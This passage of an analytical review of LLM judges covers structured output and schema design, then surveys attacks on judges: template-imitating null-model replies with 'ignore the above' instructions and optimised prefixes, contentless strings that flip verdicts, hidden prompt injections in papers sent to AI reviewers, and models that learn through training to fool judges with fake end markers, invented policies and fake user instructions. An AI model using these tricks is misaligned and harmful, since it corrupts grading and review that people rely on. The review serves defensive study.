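Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, and tested only one model. The four-point gain on last letters amounts to six of 150 questions, which casts doubt on a large loss but is too small to establish a gain. Geng and colleagues later used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and four enforcement programs, and accuracy was the same as without enforcement or up to 3.7 percentage points higher. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) calls Kurt's rebuttal compelling but still concludes that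 structured outputs can hurt performance.

Later work explains much of the disagreement by separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats on maths, science and logic problems, and some of the models on writing as well. For the six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. They found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it even without enforcement. So Tam and colleagues were right that a required format can make a model reason worse, and Kurt was right that blocking tokens isn't the main reason.

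Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and some improved. Enforcing an unusual format could still cause large losses. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59.4 percentage points when the software enforced XML, but rose by 2.2 with JSON. The open models recovered most of their lost accuracy when they were allowed to reason freely before writing the formatted answer. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly finds that a format can severely harm a weak model without harming a strong one.

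The most recent experiments favour enforcement more clearly. Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without enforcement, and found that enforcing both format rules and limits on the answer consistently improved accuracy. They found the largest gains, up to 17.4 points, from limits on the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task. Their proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't rule out the small loss that Lee and colleagues found. If the model reasons inside the JSON record, enforcement also applies to the reasoning and can change it, for better or worse.

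Almost all of this evidence comes from problems with one correct answer, but *AgentJudgeBench* compared a JSON prompt with a free-form prompt for judges. JSON raised agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points for one pairing of judge and judged model. For a second pairing, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy items and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The JSON prompt also asked for a separate verdict on each criterion, which might have helped in any format. A current model can probably judge in JSON without much loss of accuracy, but an operator with a small open model should check.

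### Does structured output remove bias?

Improving a judge's accuracy wouldn't necessarily reduce its bias. *GIM* claims that structured output reduces judges' biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. It cites a 2023 paper on judge bias as support.

It isn't obvious how a schema would reduce a judge's preference for length or position. When the score is a single token, a schema that allows only the digits 1 to 5 doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. If an essay's length makes a judge twice as likely to give it a 5 as a 4, that ratio stays the same after the software blocks everything except the five digits. A preference for position can only arise when a judge compares texts, and *GIM*'s judges instead check each answer against a list of criteria or a reference answer. Narrow criteria, such as whether an answer gives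 the length of a side as 12 metres, leave little room for a preference for longer answers, so they could explain an improvement even if the schema had no effect.

Bias can persist under a schema. The five judges in *GIM* all used structured output, but their leniency still differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. *GIM* corrects for this statistically by estimating each judge's leniency. The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study all returned JSON, and their leniency also varied widely.

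*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) directly compares free-text and JSON answers, though the models approved or denied requests rather than giving scores. The researchers suspected that JSON might protect models from emotional appeals by leaving no room for an emotional argument. They tested eight models on nine scenarios, with 2,880 runs in free text and 2,880 with a JSON schema. The appeals shifted decisions by −0.8% in free text and −0.5% in JSON, and the uncertainty in each figure was several times larger than the difference. JSON therefore didn't explain the models' resistance to the appeals. But the models had almost no bias even in free text, so the comparison can't show whether a schema would reduce a strong bias.

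There is therefore little reason to expect a schema to make a judge fairer. An operator can test this by having the judge score the same texts using the same prompt, with and without enforcement, and comparing both the average scores and the accuracy.

### Designing a schema for a judge

The most important addition is a value that lets the judge abstain. OpenAI's documentation, as Lin quotes it, gives a content moderation example in which the field for the type of violation is "null" if there is no violation. The school's score field could permit "cannot rate" as well as the five digits. For the illegible essay, the judge would then most likely choose "cannot rate", with its original probability of 0.60.

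The "cannot rate" value is better placed in the score field than in a separate one. With two fields, the judge could declare an essay unratable and still give it a 4. JSON Schema, the usual language for such schemas, has if-then rules that could prevent this, but the programs that enforce schemas don't support all of its features. Even the most complete open program that Geng and colleagues tested in 2025 passed every test in only 13 of 45 categories of features. Another let through at least some invalid records in 38 categories. Programs can also block valid output, so the school should check that its judge can produce every permitted value, including "cannot rate".

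Judges tend to underuse neutral verdicts, so the instructions should name the cases for abstaining: a blank or illegible essay, one in the wrong language, or one that contains instructions to the grader. A person should look at these essays, because if the software leaves them out or gives them a default mark, the problem that abstention was meant to solve returns. The software also shouldn't let a pupil escape a low mark by deliberately making an essay unratable.

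The field for reasons should normally come before the field for the score, but if a judge's written critiques are often wrong, the operator should test both orders. Operators should also check the order in actual replies, because requesting the right one may not be enough, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo results show. A weaker model may do better if it reasons in free text and the software enforces the schema only on the final record. Nguyen and colleagues did this within a single reply, adding fewer than 15 tokens.

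The definition of each score should exist in only one place. Lin recommends the system prompt as the default because it matched or beat the schema on nearly every model. If a schema needs descriptions too, a program can generate both texts from the same file, so that a change to the rubric reaches both. Lin's conflict test measures how much a judge relies on the schema by running one set of items with correct descriptions and again with deliberately wrong ones. The two runs together take fewer than 100 calls.

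Finally, the operator should control the schema as strictly as the prompt template. A grading service can let customers choose from approved schemas without accepting new ones. If it must accept new schemas, it should at least reject any that omit part of the scale or fix the content of a field the judge is supposed to write. Automatic checks for suspicious wording will miss some attacks, as the split version of the Constrained Decoding Attack shows, but it is easy to detect that a schema leaves out 1, 2 or 3. The service should also store the exact schema with every mark, so that an auditor who sees only 4s and 5s can check whether the judge could have given a lower score.

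## Submissions that imitate the judge's template

A pupil who can't change the school's schema can still write an essay that looks like part of the school's prompt. After two lines of the essay, the pupil could insert a copy of the school's headings, an easier question and a new space for the answer. The judge receives the template and the essay as one text, so it may mark the answer to the easier question instead. A pupil who adds a fake grading is trying to influence how the judge approaches the real task, while one who imitates the template is trying to replace that task.

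### A constant reply that topped the rankings

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of imitation with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks. They entered it in three benchmarks that rank language models by a judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 requests) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500) compare each answer with a reference model's answer, while MT-Bench (80) scores each answer from 1 to 10. The judge in all three was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

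The first constant replies, each submitted unchanged for every prompt, were meant to persuade the judge. Some contained self-praise or claims to meet every criterion, and others contained instructions to give a particular verdict. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a reply that imitated the benchmark's template did far better.

AlpacaEval's template shows the judge the request, then two answers labelled "m" and "M", then an instruction to output only the label of the better answer. In the default order, the null model's reply comes second, as M. The reply appears to end almost at once, but continues with an instruction to ignore the answers above and a copy of the template's headings. Under these headings are a fake request to output nothing and two fake answers, both empty, with M first and m second.

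If the judge mistakes the imitation template for the real one, it has to compare two identical answers that both follow the request perfectly. The template doesn't allow a tie, and GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the judge outputs M, the null model's real label.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't stop the attack. The null model's reply now comes first, as m, and the competitor's real answer follows as M. The prompt appears to contain a request to output nothing, an empty answer from m and a full answer from M. The judge picks m because M seems not to have followed the request. The null model can therefore win in both orders, for different reasons. Averaging over both orders, the usual correction for slot bias, would count these two mistakes as a real preference for the null model.

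The table compares the null model with the best verified results before October 2024. AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reply | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Structured reply with optimised prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
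| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The structured reply was short, so the adjustment for length bias raised its win rate by 17 percentage points, making the attack more effective.

The optimised prefix is a string of mostly meaningless tokens placed before the structured text. To find it, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly changed one random token and kept the change if it didn't increase the loss

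L = −Σⱼ log P(null model wins | request j)

The sum runs over a few practice requests, and L falls as the judge becomes more likely to choose the null model. For AlpacaEval, they used ten requests from a public collection and ran 384 steps. They did not need the benchmark's own requests, so keeping those secret would not have prevented the attack.

### What the structure contributed

Persuasive replies that commanded the judge to choose them failed, so a command alone was not enough. Randomly optimised words without the structure also failed, winning 0%. Imitating the template closely made a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues kept the counterfeit request and empty answers but removed some of the copied headings, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 76.8% to 38.8%, and removing more of the template's text reduced it to 16.9%. However, every structured version also told the judge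 to ignore what came before, so these tests don't show how well the structure would work without that command.

The structured replies also changed the format of the judge's answer. MT-Bench scores one answer at a time, so the reply written for it couldn't exploit a preference for the first position. Instead, it presented a fake request to print nothing, followed by an empty answer that appeared to obey perfectly. It also told the judge to begin with the opening brackets of the score, although the real template asks for an explanation first. The optimised Arena-Hard reply similarly told the judge to skip its explanation. A judge that complies gives its verdict before writing anything that might reveal the mistake. The researchers didn't measure how much this change contributed.

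### Other judges and attempted defences

The structured reply that fooled GPT-4 worked far less well on other judges. Its length-adjusted win rate was 13.5% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. After a new search for a prefix, the rates with the two Llama judges rose to about 95%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models better at following instructions are more susceptible. Position may also matter, because Llama-3-70B preferred the last answer, which in the counterfeit pair carries the competitor's label. In the swapped order, the attack doesn't depend on a preference for the first position, and there the structured reply did improve the null model's chances with this judge.

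More recent experiments suggest that the original reply would often fail today, although its principle still works. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gave judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie. With neutral criteria, gpt-oss-120b did so about 98% of the time. A tie option could block one step of the attack, but AlpacaEval's template doesn't have one. Even with that option, some judges still choose between identical answers, as Nemotron often did in Gondara and colleagues' experiment.

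Newer models can still mistake forged delimiters for real ones. Delimiters are the characters that mark where a field or record begins and ends. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, on data in which an attacker had inserted forged delimiters. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON records and 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web page structure. These models weren't acting as judges, but a judge that reads its submissions in JSON also has to tell real delimiters from forged ones.

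Zheng and colleagues also tested several defences, including keeping the exact template secret. They optimised a prefix on four paraphrased templates and tried it on the official one. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the prefix still achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 92.1%. However, the paraphrases changed the sentences and kept the headings and field names, which the reply imitates. The test therefore provides little evidence about prompt layouts with markers that an attacker can't predict.

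A filter for improbable text also failed to catch the structured reply, probably because template headings are ordinary English. The researchers had set the filter's threshold to accept all of GPT-4's ordinary answers. Reminding the judge to prioritise the first instruction lowered the reply's win rate only from 76.8% to 62.5%. Randomly inserting or replacing characters at a rate of 20% reduced the win rate to almost zero, but even a rate of 1.25% did the same to the win rate of GPT-4o's honest answers.

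### Passing verdicts for answers with no content

Some submissions get a favourable verdict without imitating a whole form. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response, and label the response correct or incorrect. While training a model on such a judge's verdicts, they found by accident that the judge kept accepting the model's responses even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase that introduces a solution.

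The researchers then tested ten contentless responses on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution", in English and other languages. None answers a question, so any that a judge accepts is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates for selected judges, with GSM8K results for two of the responses and overall results for all ten.

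| Judge | Colon, GSM8K | "Solution", GSM8K | Average, all tests | Highest, any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 40.1% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 16.9% | 29.3% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 90.5% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 25.4% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.2% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

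Larger judges weren't always safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave accurate verdicts and had fairly low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The judge may be solving the question itself, matching its own solution to the reference answer and accepting the response without checking it. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of harder problems, which gives this explanation some support. On NaturalReasoning, which contains more general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

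Asking the judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues combined reasoning with a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Reasoning may give a small judge more opportunity to solve the question itself and overlook that the response is empty.

To fix this, the researchers trained a judge on such responses. They had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect because opening sentences usually introduce a solution without giving any of it. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, but the new judge rejected almost all of them, and its verdicts still agreed closely with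 human ones.

Much of the reduction in false positives came from the ordinary examples. Another judge, trained from the same base model on those 160,000 examples alone, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model and 0.1% for Master-RM-7B. The extra sentences helped most in the worst case, reducing the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### Searching for strings that flip a verdict

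Resistance to ten known strings doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search for strings that turn a judge's "No" into a "Yes". The verdict depends on the difference

F = z_No − z_Yes

where each z is the score, or logit, that the model gives to that word before converting scores into probabilities. The ratio P(Yes)/P(No) equals e^(−F). If a string lowers F from 2 to −1, a "Yes" goes from about one seventh as likely as a "No" to 2.7 times as likely.

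The program builds strings of up to seven tokens from continuations to which the model assigns high probability, then tests which ones make F negative. Those that do are mostly short pieces of plausible text or template, unlike the meaningless prefixes in the null-model study. A model in training could therefore produce them by chance.

The attack success rate was the share of questions on which at least one string from a large pool worked. When the string replaced the whole response, this rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%. With Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the best string succeeded on 32.7% of questions, the ten best together on 61.5%, and all 936 together on 99.85%. The high rates apply to an attacker who can try hundreds of strings and see the verdicts, not to a pupil who submits one essay.

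The strings were less effective when they followed a wrong answer than when they were the whole response. At least one string worked on 58.1% of questions for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge based on Llama, and on 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. The rate was at most 23% for the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges. Adding a string after a wrong answer is closer to the school's situation, because an essay normally contains other text.

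Some strings imitate the prompt's structure, with role markers or a heading for the reference answer, while others are ordinary words. When Li, Wu and Liu removed every string that contained special characters, role markers, answer headings or verdict words, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Qwen3-30B accepted the string "Okay," in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the question set. Stripping template markers from submissions would therefore do very little to protect Qwen3-30B, although it would protect Omni-Judge well.

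A judge that rarely accepts strings from other models' searches can still be vulnerable to imitations of its own template. The judge general-verifier accepted any of these transferred strings on less than 4% of questions. The researchers then wrote ten strings that forged its template's fields for the correct answer and the student's answer. At least one of these worked on 32% of MATH questions but only 1% of GSM8K questions.

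These attacks can also work on rating scales. Strings found by searching on a small Llama judge influenced a 70-billion-parameter model that rates answers from 1 to 5. The larger model gave 80.9% of poor answers a score of 4 or higher when the strings were added, compared with 37.7% without them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes other attacks that insert emojis into text under safety review. Positive emojis push judges towards a verdict of "harmless", and negative ones push them away from it.

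Li, Wu and Liu didn't test schema enforcement, but it probably wouldn't prevent these flips, since it doesn't change how probable "Yes" is relative to "No".

### What models learn by training against a judge

Training can produce such answers without a deliberate search. Li, Wu and Liu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 maths problems and rewarded it whenever Qwen3-30B accepted its answer. They gave it no attack strings. In five of ten runs, Qwen3-30B wrongly accepted at least 200 of the model's 8,000 answers, and the same happened in three of ten runs on GSM8K.

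Empty responses accounted for 88% of the false acceptances in these runs. The model also learned to imitate chat templates, for instance by repeating the label that introduces an assistant's turn. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on strings from their search, no run reached 200 false acceptances, and false acceptances of empty responses fell by more than 99%. A larger model trained against the original judge actually solved more problems but still received 96 to 191 false acceptances per run.

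Liu and colleagues found more elaborate strategies. A model they trained learned to refuse requests and invent a policy that justified the refusal. They had fine-tuned small Qwen3 judges to agree with gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train other models. Models trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges but low scores from gpt-oss-120b. The strongest models trained with judges that did reason got undeservedly high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. Those scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, then quickly, which suggests that the models had learned an effective strategy.

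The refusing model wrote a line announcing the end of its response, then added the self-praise and the invented policy. The line made the praise look as though it came from someone else. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 or so outputs they inspected.

The judge's prompt already guarded against such tricks by enclosing the model's output in markers, with instructions to treat everything between them as output and to give very low scores to text designed to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues then added rules against this specific strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

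Another Llama-3.1-8B model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a strategy closer to the null-model attack. It answered the user's request, announced the end of its output many times and then wrote a fake user instruction with extra requirements that its answer met exactly. In one example, the user had asked only for a program that takes screenshots from a video. The fake instruction added requirements for two particular headings and a particular final word.

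GPT-4.1 judged this model on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of Arena-Hard-Auto. In the screenshot example, the judge listed the invented requirements as the user's own and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them. With the benchmark's correction for style, the model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, second to OpenAI's o3 in both. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2% and came first. The model had learned through training a substitution similar to the null model's, which replaced the user's request with one that an empty answer satisfied.

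### Form or content?

The post-training study doesn't show whether the form or the content of these outputs misled the judges, because the false endings, invented rules and self-praise appeared together and Liu and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time. The judges' written explanations suggest that the content misled them. gpt-oss-120b cited the invented policy when it gave a refusal 9 out of 9, and GPT-4.1 relied on the invented requirements. But the judges may have accepted these claims as genuine instructions because of the form. A judge's explanation also isn't a reliable record of what caused its verdict.

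The other experiments suggest that how much it helps to imitate the template depends on the judge. GPT-4 was much easier to fool when the null model copied more of the template, and Omni-Judge was vulnerable mainly to strings that imitated structure. Qwen3-30B accepted empty responses and ordinary words, so imitating the template was unnecessary.

An auditor could separate the effect of imitating the template from the effect of inventing marking rules by giving a judge four versions of the same weak essay: the plain essay, one with only fake end markers and copied headings, one with invented marking rules in an ordinary paragraph, and one with both. If only the version with both gets a higher mark, the judge is probably accepting the rules because they look like part of the template. If the rules raise the mark just as much in an ordinary paragraph, removing headings and markers from submissions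 won't solve the problem.

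## Requests for a perfect score in automated peer review

Like the pupil, a researcher may gain from a score that their paper doesn't deserve. Several teams have tested how AI reviewers respond to papers with hidden requests for a positive review or a perfect score. The requests are usually in white or microscopic text, so people overlook them, but many programs that extract text from PDFs pass them on to the model.

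The measured effects of the hidden texts range from none to the acceptance of every paper. Some of the texts are plain requests. Others imitate the record the reviewer must return, so they test more directly whether an author can use the answer format to manipulate a judge.

### Hidden text shaped like the answer

In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. Their 200 documents were 125 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected in 2025, 45 that it accepted, and 30 blank conference templates, which contain formatting advice but no research. Eight open-weight models judged all 200, while five commercial models judged only 50 of them because of cost and rate limits.

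Each model scored seven criteria from 0 to 5: novelty, significance, technical soundness, empirical validation, reproducibility, related work and ethics. It had to return a JSON record with a score and a written justification for each criterion, a total out of 35 and a decision. Totals up to 15 meant some form of rejection, 16 to 20 was borderline, and 21 or more meant some form of acceptance. The judge template contained strict instructions to presume rejection, look for fatal flaws and take half a point off initial scores.

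The researchers put the hidden text in white one-point type in the bottom corner of the last page. A program converted the PDF to text, including the hidden words, and the template placed the result between markers for the start and end of the paper.

Sahoo and colleagues modelled the hidden texts on the JSON record, and write that this tricks the parser into accepting them as data. But in their set-up the parser reads only the judge's reply, so a record hidden in the paper has no effect unless the judge copies it.

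### Judging recast as paperwork

A judge normally has to evaluate a paper before it can fill in the scores. Several of the hidden texts give the scores in advance, so the judge only has to enter them.

The logging version casts the judge as an archivist storing an existing record that gives the paper full marks, which an archivist has no reason to question. The debugging version presents the task as work on another system's output format, with the perfect score as a sample value that affects nobody. The form-completion version presents a table with one missing entry, and the surrounding text makes a perfect score the obvious way to fill it.

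The researchers adapted these tasks from jailbreaks such as scenario nesting. A judge that returns seven 5s follows the operator's format perfectly but does not evaluate the paper.

The "disguise" text reads like the start of a reply in which the judge has already agreed to comply. Another text uses misspelled instructions and an invented symbol that stands for the highest score. The "flip" text presents a filled-in record as the data to output. Six strategies use persuasion, such as an invented study that confirms the paper's claims or an invented expert endorsement, and do not imitate the record.

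### Acceptance changes by model

The table shows how much the acceptance rate changed under seven of the strategies, rounded to whole percentage points.

| Judge | Disguise | Misspelling | Flip | Logging | Debugging | Form completion | Invented study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 22B | 86 | 85 | 63 | 14 | 25 | −12 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 76 | 51 | 55 | 16 | 9 | 69 |
| Falcon3 10B | 67 | 54 | 57 | 57 | 10 | −33 | 54 |
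| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48 | 45 | 47 | 32 | 21 | 14 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 1 | 24 | 34 | −1 | 3 | 27 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 35 | 26 | 35 | 35 | 2 | 26 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4 | 30 | 1 | 21 | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
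| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral Small's acceptance rate rose by as much as 86.26 percentage points, so it can have accepted at most about 14% of the documents without hidden text. GPT-5's rate didn't change under any of the 15 strategies. GPT-5 mini's didn't either, although its average total score rose by up to 1.84 points out of 35, which evidently wasn't enough to get any more papers accepted.

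Small differences among the commercial models mean little, because one paper out of 50 accounts for two percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest rise in this group, 13.04 points, when the hidden text gave it a fictional role as keeper of the records. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that when models are trained to follow complicated instructions, their reasoning can lead them to comply. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 is also a reasoning model and its scores didn't change. Size doesn't explain the results either, since most strategies had little effect on Qwen3 but a large effect on Gemma 3, which is about the same size.

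Some of the persuasive texts lowered scores instead of raising them. When the hidden text claimed that earlier reviewers had praised the paper unanimously, Falcon3's average total score fell by 4.07 points and GPT-5's by 0.96.

### What the format contributed

Form completion relies most purely on format of all the strategies in the experiment, and it was one of the weakest. It raised acceptance by an average of about half a point across the eight open models, and lowered it by 33.25 points on Falcon3. The flip and logging texts, which give the judge a filled-in record, raised acceptance by averages of 35 and 31 points, respectively.

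The excerpts that Sahoo and colleagues print suggest that the difference may simply be one of output format. The form-completion and debugging texts lead the judge towards a single line announcing a perfect total, while the flip and logging texts supply a JSON record. The study counted invalid JSON as a failed attack, so a judge that followed the form-completion text exactly would have produced a failure, even if the text had completely deceived it. A hidden record may help mainly because the judge can copy it straight into a reply that the parser will accept.

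But a hidden record isn't always effective. One strategy that supplied a record with its justifications in several languages raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by only 5 points. A strategy can also work without a record. The invented study didn't ask for any particular score or format, and it raised acceptance by an average of 37 points on the open models, slightly more than the flip text.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the format and the request, because the hidden records also contain top scores. Using a plain sentence that asks for 5s would measure the effect of the request alone. Using a record of 3s would show whether the judge copies the scores it sees, just as low marks would in a test with fake gradings.

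Tulu 3's results are a reason not to read too much into the ranking of strategies. Its acceptance rate rose by the same 35.35 points under 11 of the 15 strategies, including logging, logic puzzles and invented endorsements. This would happen if it accepted about 65% of papers without hidden text and all of them with it. The texts were so different that their design is unlikely to explain the identical increases. Perhaps almost any odd paragraph at the end of a paper would have had the same effect, but the researchers didn't test a harmless one.

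Failed replies also make the results harder to interpret. Under the study's definitions, a paper keeps its original score if the attack leads to invalid JSON. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of 13.04 points corresponds to six papers out of 46 rather than 50, which suggests that the calculation left some papers out. If those were mostly weak papers, leaving them out would raise the acceptance rate even if no score changed.

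In one printed example, Mistral Small gave a blank conference template full marks under the misspelling strategy, and its explanation attributed the top value to the formatting guidelines. Its record has eight score fields because it splits novelty and originality, which the rubric treats as one criterion. All eight contain a 5, which adds up to 40, but the recorded total is 35. The hidden text has the same total, so the judge probably copied it from there. The record also lacks the required justifications, so unless the researchers shortened the example for print, their parser can't have checked the structure very closely.

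An operator could catch this mistake by having the parser add up the scores itself, but a record with seven 5s and a total of 35 would still pass.

Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the same template much better. It refused to give every field the top value and wrote that the document contained no research. It returned no JSON, so the study counted the attack as a failure. In a working review system, the same reply would leave the paper without a score.

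### A score that weighs changed decisions

Sahoo and colleagues argue that raising a score from 3 to 5 out of 35 matters less than turning a rejection into an acceptance. Their Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score, or WAVS, therefore combines three quantities:

WAVS = 0.2 × inflation + 0.4 × flip + 0.4 × risk

If S is the original total and S′ the total with hidden text, then

inflation = max(0, S′ − S) / 35  and  risk = Ω × S′ / 35

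Ω is how bad it would be to accept the document. It is 1 for a blank template, 0.6 for a paper that human reviewers rejected and 0.1 for one that they accepted. The flip value is 1 for a move from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and 0.9 for any other move from rejection to acceptance. It is 0.4 for a move from rejection to borderline or from borderline to acceptance, 0.1 for a rise within the rejection levels or within the acceptance levels, and 0 if the level doesn't rise.

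Suppose hidden text raises a rejected paper from 12 to 26. Inflation is 14/35, or 0.4. The paper has moved from "weak reject" to "accept", so the flip value is 0.9. Risk is 0.6 × 26/35, or about 0.446. The result is

WAVS = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.446 ≈ 0.62

More than half of this comes from the changed decision. The researchers also considered equal weights, which would give about 0.58 here, but they wanted changed decisions and risky acceptances to dominate the score.

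The risk term in WAVS depends only on the final score, so a judge that gives the same rejected paper a 26 with and without hidden text still gets a WAVS of about 0.18. WAVS therefore combines susceptibility to manipulation with ordinary leniency. An operator deciding whether to use a judge may want to know about both, but someone studying hidden text should look at the change in scores separately.

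### Plain requests for a good review

Simpler injected prompts can work at least as well. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Placing brief praise and a request for high scores before the paper raised GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate from 54% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 85% to 100%, counting "borderline accept" and better as acceptance.

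Some models accepted so many papers without any request that their acceptance rates could barely rise. Mistral Medium accepted 99% of the papers, while 43% of the human scores were favourable. Keuper therefore also tested a request for low scores, which reduced acceptance to 0% on five of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate, which was 94% without a request, fell to 0%.

DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 hardly reacted to either request. They also broke the answer format most often. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were values that aren't on ICLR's scale, usually a 4. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. But these three models also wrote summaries that had little in common with the human ones, so they may not have processed the papers properly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is an exception, because it gave invalid ratings 56% of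 the time but the request for low scores still cut its acceptance rate from 98% to 47%.

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, found much weaker effects. They hid several sentences urging acceptance on every page of 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o mini's average score rose by about 0.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 0.4 to 0.45, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's didn't change significantly. GPT-4o mini gave one paper a 1 and criticised the hidden request in its review. The researchers conclude that detection leads to a penalty, but they describe only this case.

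*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, also found a small average effect. It tested GPT-5 mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The researchers altered the font so that a person would see harmless words while the model received a request for a positive review. The average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21, and the topics of the written comments hardly changed.

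*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) tested the same font trick on 898 papers and 12 models, with a general request placed at the start of each paper. At each of three conferences, among papers that had scored below 8 without the request, adding it raised the scores of about three quarters with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 7% to 13% with GPT-5.4.

### Why the studies disagree

Different models account for part of the disagreement, but GPT-5 mini appears in four of the studies with very different results.

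| Study | Hidden text | Effect on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | 15 strategies, at the end of the paper | No change in acceptance rate |
| Keuper | Praise and a request for high scores, before the paper | Acceptance rose from 54% to 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | General request for a positive review | Average score rose by 0.35 |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | General request, at the start of the paper | 10% to 20% of papers below 8 scored higher |

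The effects are somewhat more similar than they look. ICLR's scale has no 7, so a paper that improves on a 6 jumps to 8. If 17.5% of papers rose from 6 to 8 and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.35. An average rise of 0.35 and a rise in 10% to 20% of papers could therefore describe much the same behaviour. Keuper's measure differs in that a rise from 5 to 6 moves a paper from rejected to accepted.

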